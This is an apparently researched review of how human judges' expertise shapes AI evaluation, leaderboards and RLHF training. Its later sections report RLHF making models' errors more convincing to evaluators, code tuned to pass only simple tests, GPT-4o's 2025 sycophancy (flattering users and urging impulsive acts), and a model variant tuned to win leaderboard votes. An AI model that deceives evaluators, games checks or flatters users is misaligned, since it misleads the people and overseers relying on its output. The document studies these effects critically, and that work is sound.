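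Trained readers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. Given each group's win rates, these values imply that two trained readers would agree about 77 per cent of the time and two general readers about 55 per cent. On style, kappa was 0.58 for trained readers and 0.10 for general readers. With fine-tuning, kappa for quality rose to 0.67 among trained readers but only to 0.12 among general readers.

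General readers agreed little with one another (kappa 0.08), but their combined vote still carries information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.62 for the joint verdict of 19 general readers on a pair and 0.68 for that of three trained readers, so the two are roughly equally repeatable. A second panel of general readers would probably favour many of the same passages as the first, for reasons that trained readers do not share.

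### The share of trained readers at which the winner changes

With prompted text, a team could have reported either a human win or an AI win on quality, depending on whom it recruited. Let *s* be the share of votes that come from trained readers. With unrounded win rates of 27.3 and 57.4 per cent, the AI's overall win rate is

27.3*s* + 57.4(1 − *s*).

This equals 50 when *s* is 0.246, so the AI beats the human writers only if trained readers cast fewer than about a quarter of the votes. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the two groups' votes separate. Had they pooled them, trained readers would have cast 3 in every 22 votes, and the AI would have won 53 per cent of the comparisons. With equal numbers of trained and general readers on the panel, it would have won 42 per cent.

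The tipping point could be anywhere between 15 and 38 per cent, based on the ends of the confidence intervals for both groups. It also differs sharply between models, as the win rates for quality show.

| Prompted model | Trained readers: AI win rate | General readers: AI win rate | Trained share above which humans win |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 60% | 59% |
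| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19% | 50% | 1% |

Claude would still have beaten the human writers if half the panel had been trained readers, but Gemini would have lost with even a small share of them. Trained readers put Claude far ahead of Gemini and GPT-4o, while general readers put GPT-4o level with Claude or slightly ahead. Each model was compared with a different set of 50 human passages, so these rows allow only a rough comparison between models.

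After fine-tuning, both groups gave the AI more than half their votes, so the mix of readers changes only the size of its win, between 58 and 70 per cent. An evaluator who knows each group's win rate can check whether the mix decides the winner, which happens only when one rate is above 50 per cent and the other is below.

The mix of readers in a self-selected audience is unknown. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 people compared AI and human passages, and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages. That is a good estimate for people who take *New York Times* quizzes, but the result is close enough that a shift of a few percentage points in the mix of readers could reverse it.

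### Literary training or recognition of AI style

Trained readers could have rated the prompted passages lower because they know good prose (domain expertise) or because they recognised and disliked patterns typical of chatbot writing (LLM familiarity). Chakrabarty and colleagues divided readers by training in writing, so comparing the groups cannot separate these two explanations.

The researchers tried to measure the effect of a recognisable AI style. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, gave each passage a score from 0 to 1 for how machine-written it seemed. In the prompted condition, a trained reader's chance of choosing a passage as better written fell from 69 per cent at a score of 0.1 to 31 per cent at a score of 0.9. Over the same range, a general reader's chance rose from 44 to 56 per cent. On this evidence, a detectable AI style made only trained readers less likely to choose a passage.

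However, Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score is close to a simple label of "AI" or "human". At the two ends of the scale, the fitted chances that trained readers would prefer a passage are 73 and 27 per cent, almost exactly the win rates of the human and AI passages. The analysis therefore largely repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human writing. Any other trait the AI passages shared, such as weak characters or tidy endings, would have produced the same pattern.

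Clichés were denser in passages with high detector scores, and a further analysis found that they accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between detectability and trained readers' choices. This also leaves open whether those readers were responding to signs of AI writing or to poor writing, because a cliché is both.

Trained readers' written reasons mostly concern craft. In one example, all three readers preferred a human imitation of Junot Díaz to Gemini's, complaining that Gemini's was sentimental, was full of overwrought metaphors, and tended to explain feelings instead of showing them. But Chakrabarty and colleagues selected this example for print, so it may not be typical, and the reasons readers gave may not be the ones that determined their choices.

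Specialists' and general readers' support for GPT-4o's prose differed by 43 points when the model was prompted and by 12 after it was fine-tuned. The AI detector Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages, so the gap may have narrowed because the AI style was harder to recognise. It may also have narrowed because the prose improved, since fine-tuning removed the model's tics and gave it a more distinctive voice. The remaining 12 points are harder to explain by recognition, unless people can see signs that the detector misses.

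The trained readers had also written the human passages that were compared with the AI text. None of them judged their own passage, but they came from the same kind of workshops as the other writers and may have shared their taste. Some of their preference for human text could therefore be a preference for writing like their own.

A cleaner design would recruit four groups, crossing literary training with LLM familiarity. The two can occur separately, since three of Russell and colleagues' non-experts worked with language but could not recognise AI articles. If heavy chatbot users with no literary training also marked the prompted passages down, recognition would be the more likely cause. Editors could also remove typical AI phrases from some passages and add them to human ones, without changing the plot or structure. After voting, each reader would say which passage they thought was the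 AI's.

Even that design compares people who chose their own training. To test whether recognising AI text changes preferences, researchers could teach a random half of the readers to spot it with feedback on labelled pairs, as Milička and colleagues did in the Czech experiment, and then have everyone vote. If only the taught readers turned against the AI passages, recognising the style must have changed their preferences.

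### Machine translation

Translation researchers had already argued over whose judgement should count. In 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. The team defined parity as no significant difference between raters' scores for the machine and for human translators. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

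Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then showed translations from the same test to professional translators. When these judges compared the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine translation in 50 per cent of cases and the human one in 41 per cent, not a significant difference. When they saw whole documents, they preferred the human translation in 52 per cent of cases and the machine one in 37 per cent. They found the human translations more fluent in both conditions. A sentence can be accurate on its own but inconsistent with the rest of the document, for example by giving a company a different name from the one used a paragraph earlier.

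Professional skill alone therefore did not overturn the verdict on accuracy, because the translators also needed a task in which the errors were visible. However, when Antonio Toral and colleagues re-examined the same claim in 2018, they found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-professionals did and separated human from machine translations more clearly. They also pointed out that part of the Chinese test material was itself translated from English, which made it easier for the machine.

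Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google ran a much larger comparison in 2021. They had professional translators read the output of leading systems in context and mark every error by type and severity, then calculated scores from those errors. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking and placed human translations clearly above machine translations. Some automatic measures matched the professionals' ranking better than the crowd workers did.

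Marking errors has since become a standard way of judging translation. WMT, the field's annual competition, adopted a simplified version in 2024, in which raters highlight each error, label it minor or major, and then give the passage an overall score. Because the errors are marked, a second person can check the raters' work. The method suits translation because that person can compare a claimed error with the source text, whereas a short story has no source text. The parity dispute concerns systems that are now many years old, so it doesn't show how current models compare with professional translators.

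### Leaderboard voters compared with specialists

Public leaderboards let anyone judge. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's voters as a large and shifting public whose standards may change over time. It would be useful to know how much these voters' choices differ from specialists' choices.

Specialists disagree among themselves, so counting their disagreements with general readers is not enough. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts each made 1,050 ratings of conversations, and mostly but not always agreed. The researchers argue against treating expert labels as the truth. They say the fair comparison is between the crowd's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with one another.

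Voters on one coding platform agreed with specialists about as often as the specialists agreed with each other. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes the platform, where people run two models' programs and then compare them. Two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, judged 470 of the same sessions without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the voters 80.4 per cent of the time and the other 86.0 per cent. The two programmers agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time.

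This may be because people who go to a website to compare programs are probably programmers themselves, and because running the code lets even visitors who cannot read it see whether a button works. Neither advantage applies to a legal argument or a summary of medical research.

*SciArena* (2025) covers questions that models answer from the scientific literature, where checking is harder. The researchers examined 133 votes from the site's community and classed 73.7 per cent as clearly reasonable, 17.3 per cent as acceptable but open to dispute, and 9.0 per cent as wrong. This test is more lenient than the one for code, because the researchers assessed votes already cast, and a checker who would have voted for the other answer may still call a vote acceptable.

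### Rankings from crowds and from experts

Two groups of raters can disagree about many single answers and still rank models the same way, since errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared both individual verdicts and overall rankings using MultiPref, a collection of 10,461 comparisons among six models. Two crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening test rated each pair. To avoid having to break ties, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6 per cent of these pairs and named opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, but they ranked the six models in the same order.

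Jha warns against drawing much reassurance from this. Replacing the experts' votes with the crowd's changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, which can alter the order when models are close. Two models 0.8 points apart had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places, but did not. If more models occupied the same range of win rates, the gaps would shrink, and Jha estimates the chance that at least one would change position as follows.

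| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the change of judges moves at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

The estimate assumes that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts follow a bell curve, and Jha measured the shifts on only six models. A second group of crowd workers would also have moved the win rates a little, so not all of the shift is due to expertise.

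The same paper also compares judges on MT-bench, a set of 80 test questions. Its creators and a group of recruited experts had both judged some of the same answers. Jha found that on the 246 items where each group agreed internally, the two groups named opposite winners 8.5 per cent of the time. Experts and crowd workers on MultiPref did so at nearly the same rate, although both MT-bench groups could be considered experts. The tasks differ, but the similar rates suggest that expertise may explain less of the disagreement between experts and crowd workers than it seems to.

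An automatic judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who reports that an automatic judge agrees with humans 54 per cent of the time might have reported 47 per cent if the humans had been experts.

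The top of a large leaderboard can be far more delicate than Jha's six-model ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, studied rankings based on Bradley–Terry ratings. This method gives each model a strength score, and the chance that a model with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* is

1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The ratings are the scores that best fit all the recorded wins and losses. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough. In both, one version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Without those two votes, that version would have ranked first instead of second.

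Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7 per cent) to move GPT-4 out of first place on MT-bench, which used expert judges. They suggest that expert judges and carefully written questions probably explain why its ranking is more stable than Chatbot Arena's. However, their own results leave the experts' role uncertain. When a language model judged MT-bench instead of people, changing the leader still took 40 of 2,400 votes (1.7 per cent), hundreds of times the share needed on Chatbot Arena. The stability may also come from MT-bench comparing only six models and having a leader that was further ahead.

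When two competitors are nearly level, some small set of results will always separate them, so the fact that two votes can decide first place on Chatbot Arena does not show that its voters are careless. Huang and colleagues could change the top team in a record of 109,892 professional basketball games by removing 17, even though those results did not depend on voters' opinions. When the race on Chatbot Arena is this close, a modest change in who visits the site can also decide first place.

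Some researchers test a leaderboard's stability by leaving judges out. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a panel of experts compares research ideas written by language models and has cast more than 6,000 votes so far. The researchers dropped a random half of the judges in each of 200 trials, and the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one. This shows that they have enough votes, but it doesn't show whether other kinds of judge would produce the same ranking, because a random half of the panel has about the same mix of expertise as the whole.

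### Disagreement among specialists

The experts also disagreed about those research ideas. Two panel members judging the same pair for overall quality gave the same verdict 56.8 per cent of the time. Many of their disagreements probably involved a tie, because agreement is much better, at about 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, when a tie counts as half a vote for each side. On MultiPref, the two experts who rated the same pair gave different verdicts half the time.

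Replacing general readers with specialists doesn't guarantee that the judges will share a standard. Averaging ratings from more specialists will give a more accurate result if they disagree only because of occasional mistakes. But if they disagree about what makes a good answer, the average depends on which specialists the evaluators hired.

Studies of mental health support are clear examples of the second kind. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies written by four language models to invented messages from people in distress. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together with the rating guide, then scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the risk of harm.

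Jafari and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, to measure agreement among the psychiatrists. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, where a mistake could do the most damage.

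The three psychiatrists differed in a consistent way. One gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 for openness about the limits of an AI, including 96 per cent of those that the most lenient psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist said a reply deserved a high mark only if it plainly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply did not pose as therapy and suggested seeking professional help. Both positions are reasonable, but averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given.

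Strictness of this kind does little harm if the same three people rate every model, because a strict judge lowers all the scores alike. It becomes a problem when different psychiatrists rate different models, or when a developer sets a minimum score for release. Subtracting a constant from each psychiatrist's scores would correct for strictness, but it would not remove all of the disagreement. One psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for openness about limits had a correlation of 0.90, while the strict psychiatrist's were almost unrelated, at 0.05.

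Jafari and colleagues had only three raters, so they cannot estimate how common each outlook is among psychiatrists. They do show that training, shared instructions and practice were not enough to produce agreement.

*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement about which reply to prefer. It tested three models on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which a therapist helps a client examine the thoughts behind their distress. For each turn in a conversation, the model drafted three replies and then picked one. One draft acknowledged the client's feelings, one asked probing questions, and one offered another way of seeing the situation. Eight reviewers decided whether to keep the model's choice, replace it with another draft, or reject all three. The reviewers' kappa was between 0.024 and 0.123 for the three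 models, barely better than chance.

The same reviewers agreed more about which techniques a reply used. When they rated how strongly it used probing questions, kappa was 0.43 for one model but only 0.10 for another. They could sometimes agree that a reply used a technique without agreeing that it was the right moment to use it. The reviewers' backgrounds may have added to the disagreement, since the eight were two professors, a researcher, three graduate students and two people from industry, and not all of them were therapists. Each kappa was also calculated from only ten replies.

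If specialists could state their standards precisely, evaluators could choose which to use. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts' stated criteria help predict their scores. Nine experts scored business proposals based on patents and later described the criteria they had used. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert, first using information about the expert's background and then adding the stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model's predictions worse for seven experts, better for one and no different for one.

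The method of adjusting the model may be partly at fault, because researchers designed it for correcting facts. The experts also filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have described how they thought they ought to judge. But a rubric written from such descriptions would have the same weakness. A model trained on specialists' scores learns from the scores themselves, including whatever the specialists could not put into words.

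## Training models on the verdicts of mixed judges

Developers use people's preferences to train chatbots as well as to rank them. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), combines many judges' choices into a single score for each answer, then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The score doesn't show any differences in the judges' expertise, so the chatbot learns from a compromise among their choices.

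### From votes to a reward

The developer first has a language model write two replies to each request. A judge picks the better one, and the developer stores the request, both replies and the choice. Asking people about every reply written during training would cost too much, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Given a request and a reply, it assigns the reply a number, *r*. An algorithm adjusts these numbers to fit the recorded choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula with replies in place of models. If judges prefer one reply to another 73 per cent of the time, for instance, the preferred reply's *r* should be about one point higher.

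In the last step, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers often combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

Information about judges' expertise is lost when the developer trains the reward model, which receives the request and the reply but nothing about the judge. If a cardiologist and a first-time user disagree about advice on chest pain, each gets one vote, and the training formula treats their disagreement as random variation around a single true value. The reward model usually doesn't receive the date either, so votes count equally even if standards changed between the years they were cast.

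### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as the judge's identity. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a judge prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

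At the best fit, each answer's average predicted chance of winning matches its average chance in the data. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every opponent, so the rewards must be in the same order as those averages.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 60 per cent of the judges are experts and 40 per cent are novices, and they compare three answers to a question about a drug dose. The brief answer is correct but full of caveats. The polished answer is confident and well laid out, but wrong. The long answer is also confident and contains more errors. Experts reject both wrong answers and consider the long one worse. Novices prefer confident answers, so they rank the brief one last.

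| Answer | Experts' order | Novices' order | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief (correct) | 1st | 3rd | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Polished (wrong) | 2nd | 1st | 40% and 100% | 70% |
| Long (wrong) | 3rd | 2nd | 40% and 0% | 20% |

The fitted reward puts the polished answer first, although experts are the majority and all of them prefer the brief one. The formula predicts that the polished answer beats the brief one 58 per cent of the time, but in the data it wins only 40 per cent. The long answer causes this reversal because all judges rank it below the polished answer, which adds to the polished answer's wins. Without the long answer, the brief one would win by 60 to 40, but when the long answer is included, the brief one comes first only if experts cast more than two-thirds of the votes. The share of experts a developer needs therefore depends on which other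 answers are in the data.

The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models learn from limited data and have to generalise to answers nobody has judged. The result therefore describes what the method would learn under ideal conditions, but does not show how far a particular chatbot will go wrong.

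Mixed judges do no harm in some cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the reward ranks answers by their average value to the judges if the hidden differences amount to random noise of the same kind for every answer. This condition covers novices who make careless slips, but not those who are consistently swayed by a confident tone. More votes from the second group only make the wrong ranking more certain.

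A vote also records which answer a judge prefers but not how strongly. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. Similarly, a doctor who knows an answer could kill someone has no more influence than a novice who slightly prefers its layout. No algorithm can always recover the average value of answers from such choices, even with unlimited votes.

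Real votes depart from the single-score formula. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7 per cent of their decisive comparisons, but under the formula, their results against other models implied 60.3 per cent. Differences between voters could explain the gap, but people may also notice small differences more easily when two answers are otherwise alike. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

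As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of one number. They tested the idea on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, and they did not tell the model which instruction each rater had followed. The answers accounted for 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when the researchers analysed the two sets separately, but only 53 per cent when they combined them. The drop showed that an unrecorded factor was affecting the raters' choices.

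A developer could use this to detect that judges disagree about an answer on drug doses, but not to determine which side is right. The hidden variable in the test was also the raters' instructions, not their expertise.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for judges to catch. It used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote short programs.

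The researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to check the programs. The answer checkers had three minutes per item and the program checkers had ten. Each group judged output produced before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which was which. The researchers ran two versions of RLHF on the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with one based on Chatbot Arena votes.

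| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved more of the output, but its accuracy barely improved. Training rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which resembled the few simple tests evaluators wrote. Its faulty programs could then pass every test an evaluator thought of. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied on their tests even more.

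Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability. Their evaluators all had relevant skills but lacked time. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people need far longer than three minutes to read. A lack of expertise may have the same effect on training as a lack of time, since judges don't penalise errors they haven't found, but the experiment tested only a lack of time.

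The question-answering result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the training and found that the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input did not include the story.

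They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up accuracy had stayed at around 50. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model couldn't become more accurate, but does not fully explain why its accuracy fell as its reward rose.

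Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators, so they have not shown that people would find the corrected model's errors easier to spot. They also found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the problems and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun that experiment. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's information was deliberately limited to imitate evaluators who cannot check everything.

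On either account, the reward model in the question-answering experiment did not have access to the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The rerun suggests that a judge with access to the facts can reward correct answers, and that a model able to find those answers will then learn to give them. The 2024 figures are weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

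### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users had at the time, provides evidence from a commercial product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update's training added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

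Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated tests also looked good. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its rules for model behaviour thoroughly, so they had a lot of LLM familiarity. The company sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call".

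The case fits the idea that experienced judges notice things that ordinary users miss, but it is only one case, and OpenAI described it after the outcome was known. The testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without the second figure, nobody can judge how much weight such doubts deserve. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases based on qualitative warnings even when user tests look good.

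### The Llama 4 variant on Chatbot Arena

Meta had released its Llama 4 models three weeks before that update. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, the new name for Chatbot Arena. The version that people could download was different.

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It changed its rules, which had not specifically forbidden customised versions (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). It also added the public version to the ranking, where, according to AI News, it placed below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the variant's comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) found that the variant's replies were consistently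 longer and more heavily formatted.

Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before the release, and developers did not have to publish all their scores. If 27 equally good variants differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The paper also reports an experiment on training with the site's data. When the share of that data in a model's training rose from 0 to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a set of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has competing models on the leaderboard.

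This shows that developers can tune a model to the people who happen to vote, though not how expert those voters were. A high rank may therefore be a poor guide to how other people would judge the model.

### Formatting, length and flattery

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured what voters reward on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. They analysed 137,293 French-language votes in which the voter chose a winner, and added the appearance of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

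log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + sum of (weight × difference in each feature).

The features included bold text, headings, lists, length and variety of vocabulary. Each weight estimates how strongly a feature is associated with winning once the formula accounts for which models wrote the answers. The models' strengths then give a style-adjusted ranking.

When the formula included all the features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11 per cent higher odds of winning. For a model facing an equally strong opponent, that means winning 52.6 per cent of votes instead of 50. Greater length raised the odds by 8 per cent and more varied vocabulary by 17 per cent. Lists had no significant effect of their own.

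These effects are modest for a single vote, but they add up in a crowded ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking did not match outside tests of ability any better than the original. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and correcting for length would then remove credit it deserves. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

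Chatbot Arena had introduced a similar adjustment in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), after people asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and emotional tone to the adjustment in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), but warned that a positive tone may simply go with better answers.

Adjusting for style does not adjust for expertise. The French researchers could not analyse votes by user, so they cannot say whether bold text appeals to everyone or mainly to novices. If novices reward it and specialists ignore it, a single weight describes neither group. None of these style features measures whether an answer is true, either. This seems to matter, because *Style Over Substance* (2025), an earlier comparison of ratings, reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.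 Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that combines style adjustment with information on users' education. That comes closer to measuring expertise, although a history degree is little evidence that someone can check code.

People also tend to favour assistants that flatter them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 Americans discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one challenged the user's views. After talking briefly with each, 54.6 per cent of participants most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice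 gave the most useful advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues report only one test of experience with AI, from a separate experiment with 391 people. Participants who discussed a problem with the sycophantic assistant felt more supported than those who used the neutral one, and the difference did not depend on how often they used AI. Frequent use may therefore offer little protection against liking flattery, though participants did not choose between the assistants.

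### Whether users' preferences are the right target

Many developers would say that the whole point is to please ordinary users. In a presentation of *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues call human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". On this view, a specialist who dislikes headings has no more right to decide how a recipe should look than the person cooking from it. Nor do trained readers have more right than general readers to judge the fiction on which the two groups disagreed in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study. LMSYS also treats style as a real part of what people want from an answer.

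The argument works for matters of taste, but some preferences rest on a false belief. A person who chooses the polished answer with the wrong dose wants the right dose and thinks this answer gives it. Training on that choice rewards the model for an answer the person doesn't want. Developers could tell the two kinds of preference apart by showing a sample of voters what a specialist had noticed and asking whether they would still vote the same way. None of the studies above did this.

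People's immediate choices can also conflict with what they later find satisfying. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people talked to an assigned assistant for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, but they were less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. In its first statement about its own mistake, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

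A developer who trains a model to match users' preferences still has to decide which users. The people who vote on a public leaderboard are volunteers, and they may know much more about chatbots than a product's typical customer, or care about different things. Training on their votes fits the product to their tastes, and a developer who has recorded nothing about the voters cannot tell how much their tastes differ from the customers'.

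## How judges' standards change over time

Even the same judges may apply different standards in different years. Users of almost every popular chatbot have complained that it got worse after its release. Sometimes the company had changed the model behind the chatbot. Lingjiao Chen and two colleagues, for example, compared ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 with its June replacement and found that the two handled several tasks differently. But people who have become used to better answers might also complain about a model that hasn't changed.

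In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu test this second possibility with votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters who prefer neither answer can call a tie or say that both are bad.

### Frozen models and the voter's threshold

Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only votes on pairs of frozen models, meaning versions that do not change. These were dated releases, such as gpt-4-0314, and models that anyone can download. They excluded votes involving names such as gemini-pro, which a company can redirect to a newer version. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024.

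They describe a verdict with three quantities: the quality of each answer as the voter perceives it, *q*a and *q*b, and the voter's threshold *r*, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter answers "both are bad" when

max(*q*a, *q*b) < *r*,

that is, when even the better answer falls short. Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 4 out of 10. With a threshold of 5, the first answer wins. With a threshold of 7, both are bad. The verdict also changes if the threshold stays at 5 but the voter notices a mistake in the first answer and lowers its rating to 4.5.

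A rise in "both are bad" votes on the same two models could mean that voters demand more or that they notice more flaws. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call voters pickier in either case. The votes could also rise because people are asking harder questions or because the website is running the models differently. Comparing the same two models over time rules out a change of model, but the researchers had to test these other explanations separately.

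Their statistical analysis gives each pair its own starting level and measures only changes within pairs. Otherwise, the arrival of better models would hide any change in the voters. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4 per cent in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, although a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against one from May 2023.

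### Harsher verdicts and a stable ranking

Voters comparing the same two frozen models rejected both answers more often as time went on. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent over the period and grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024 alone, it grew by 1.91 points a month.

The simplest evidence comes from fourteen pairs that received fifty or more votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the share rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month.

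The size of the long-run change is less certain than its direction. Ninety-two per cent of the votes were cast in 2024, and half of all votes compared models that were on the site together for about two months or less. The estimate for the full period therefore comes from linking many short, overlapping records. Among the few pairs with records of at least six months, most of them older downloadable models, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

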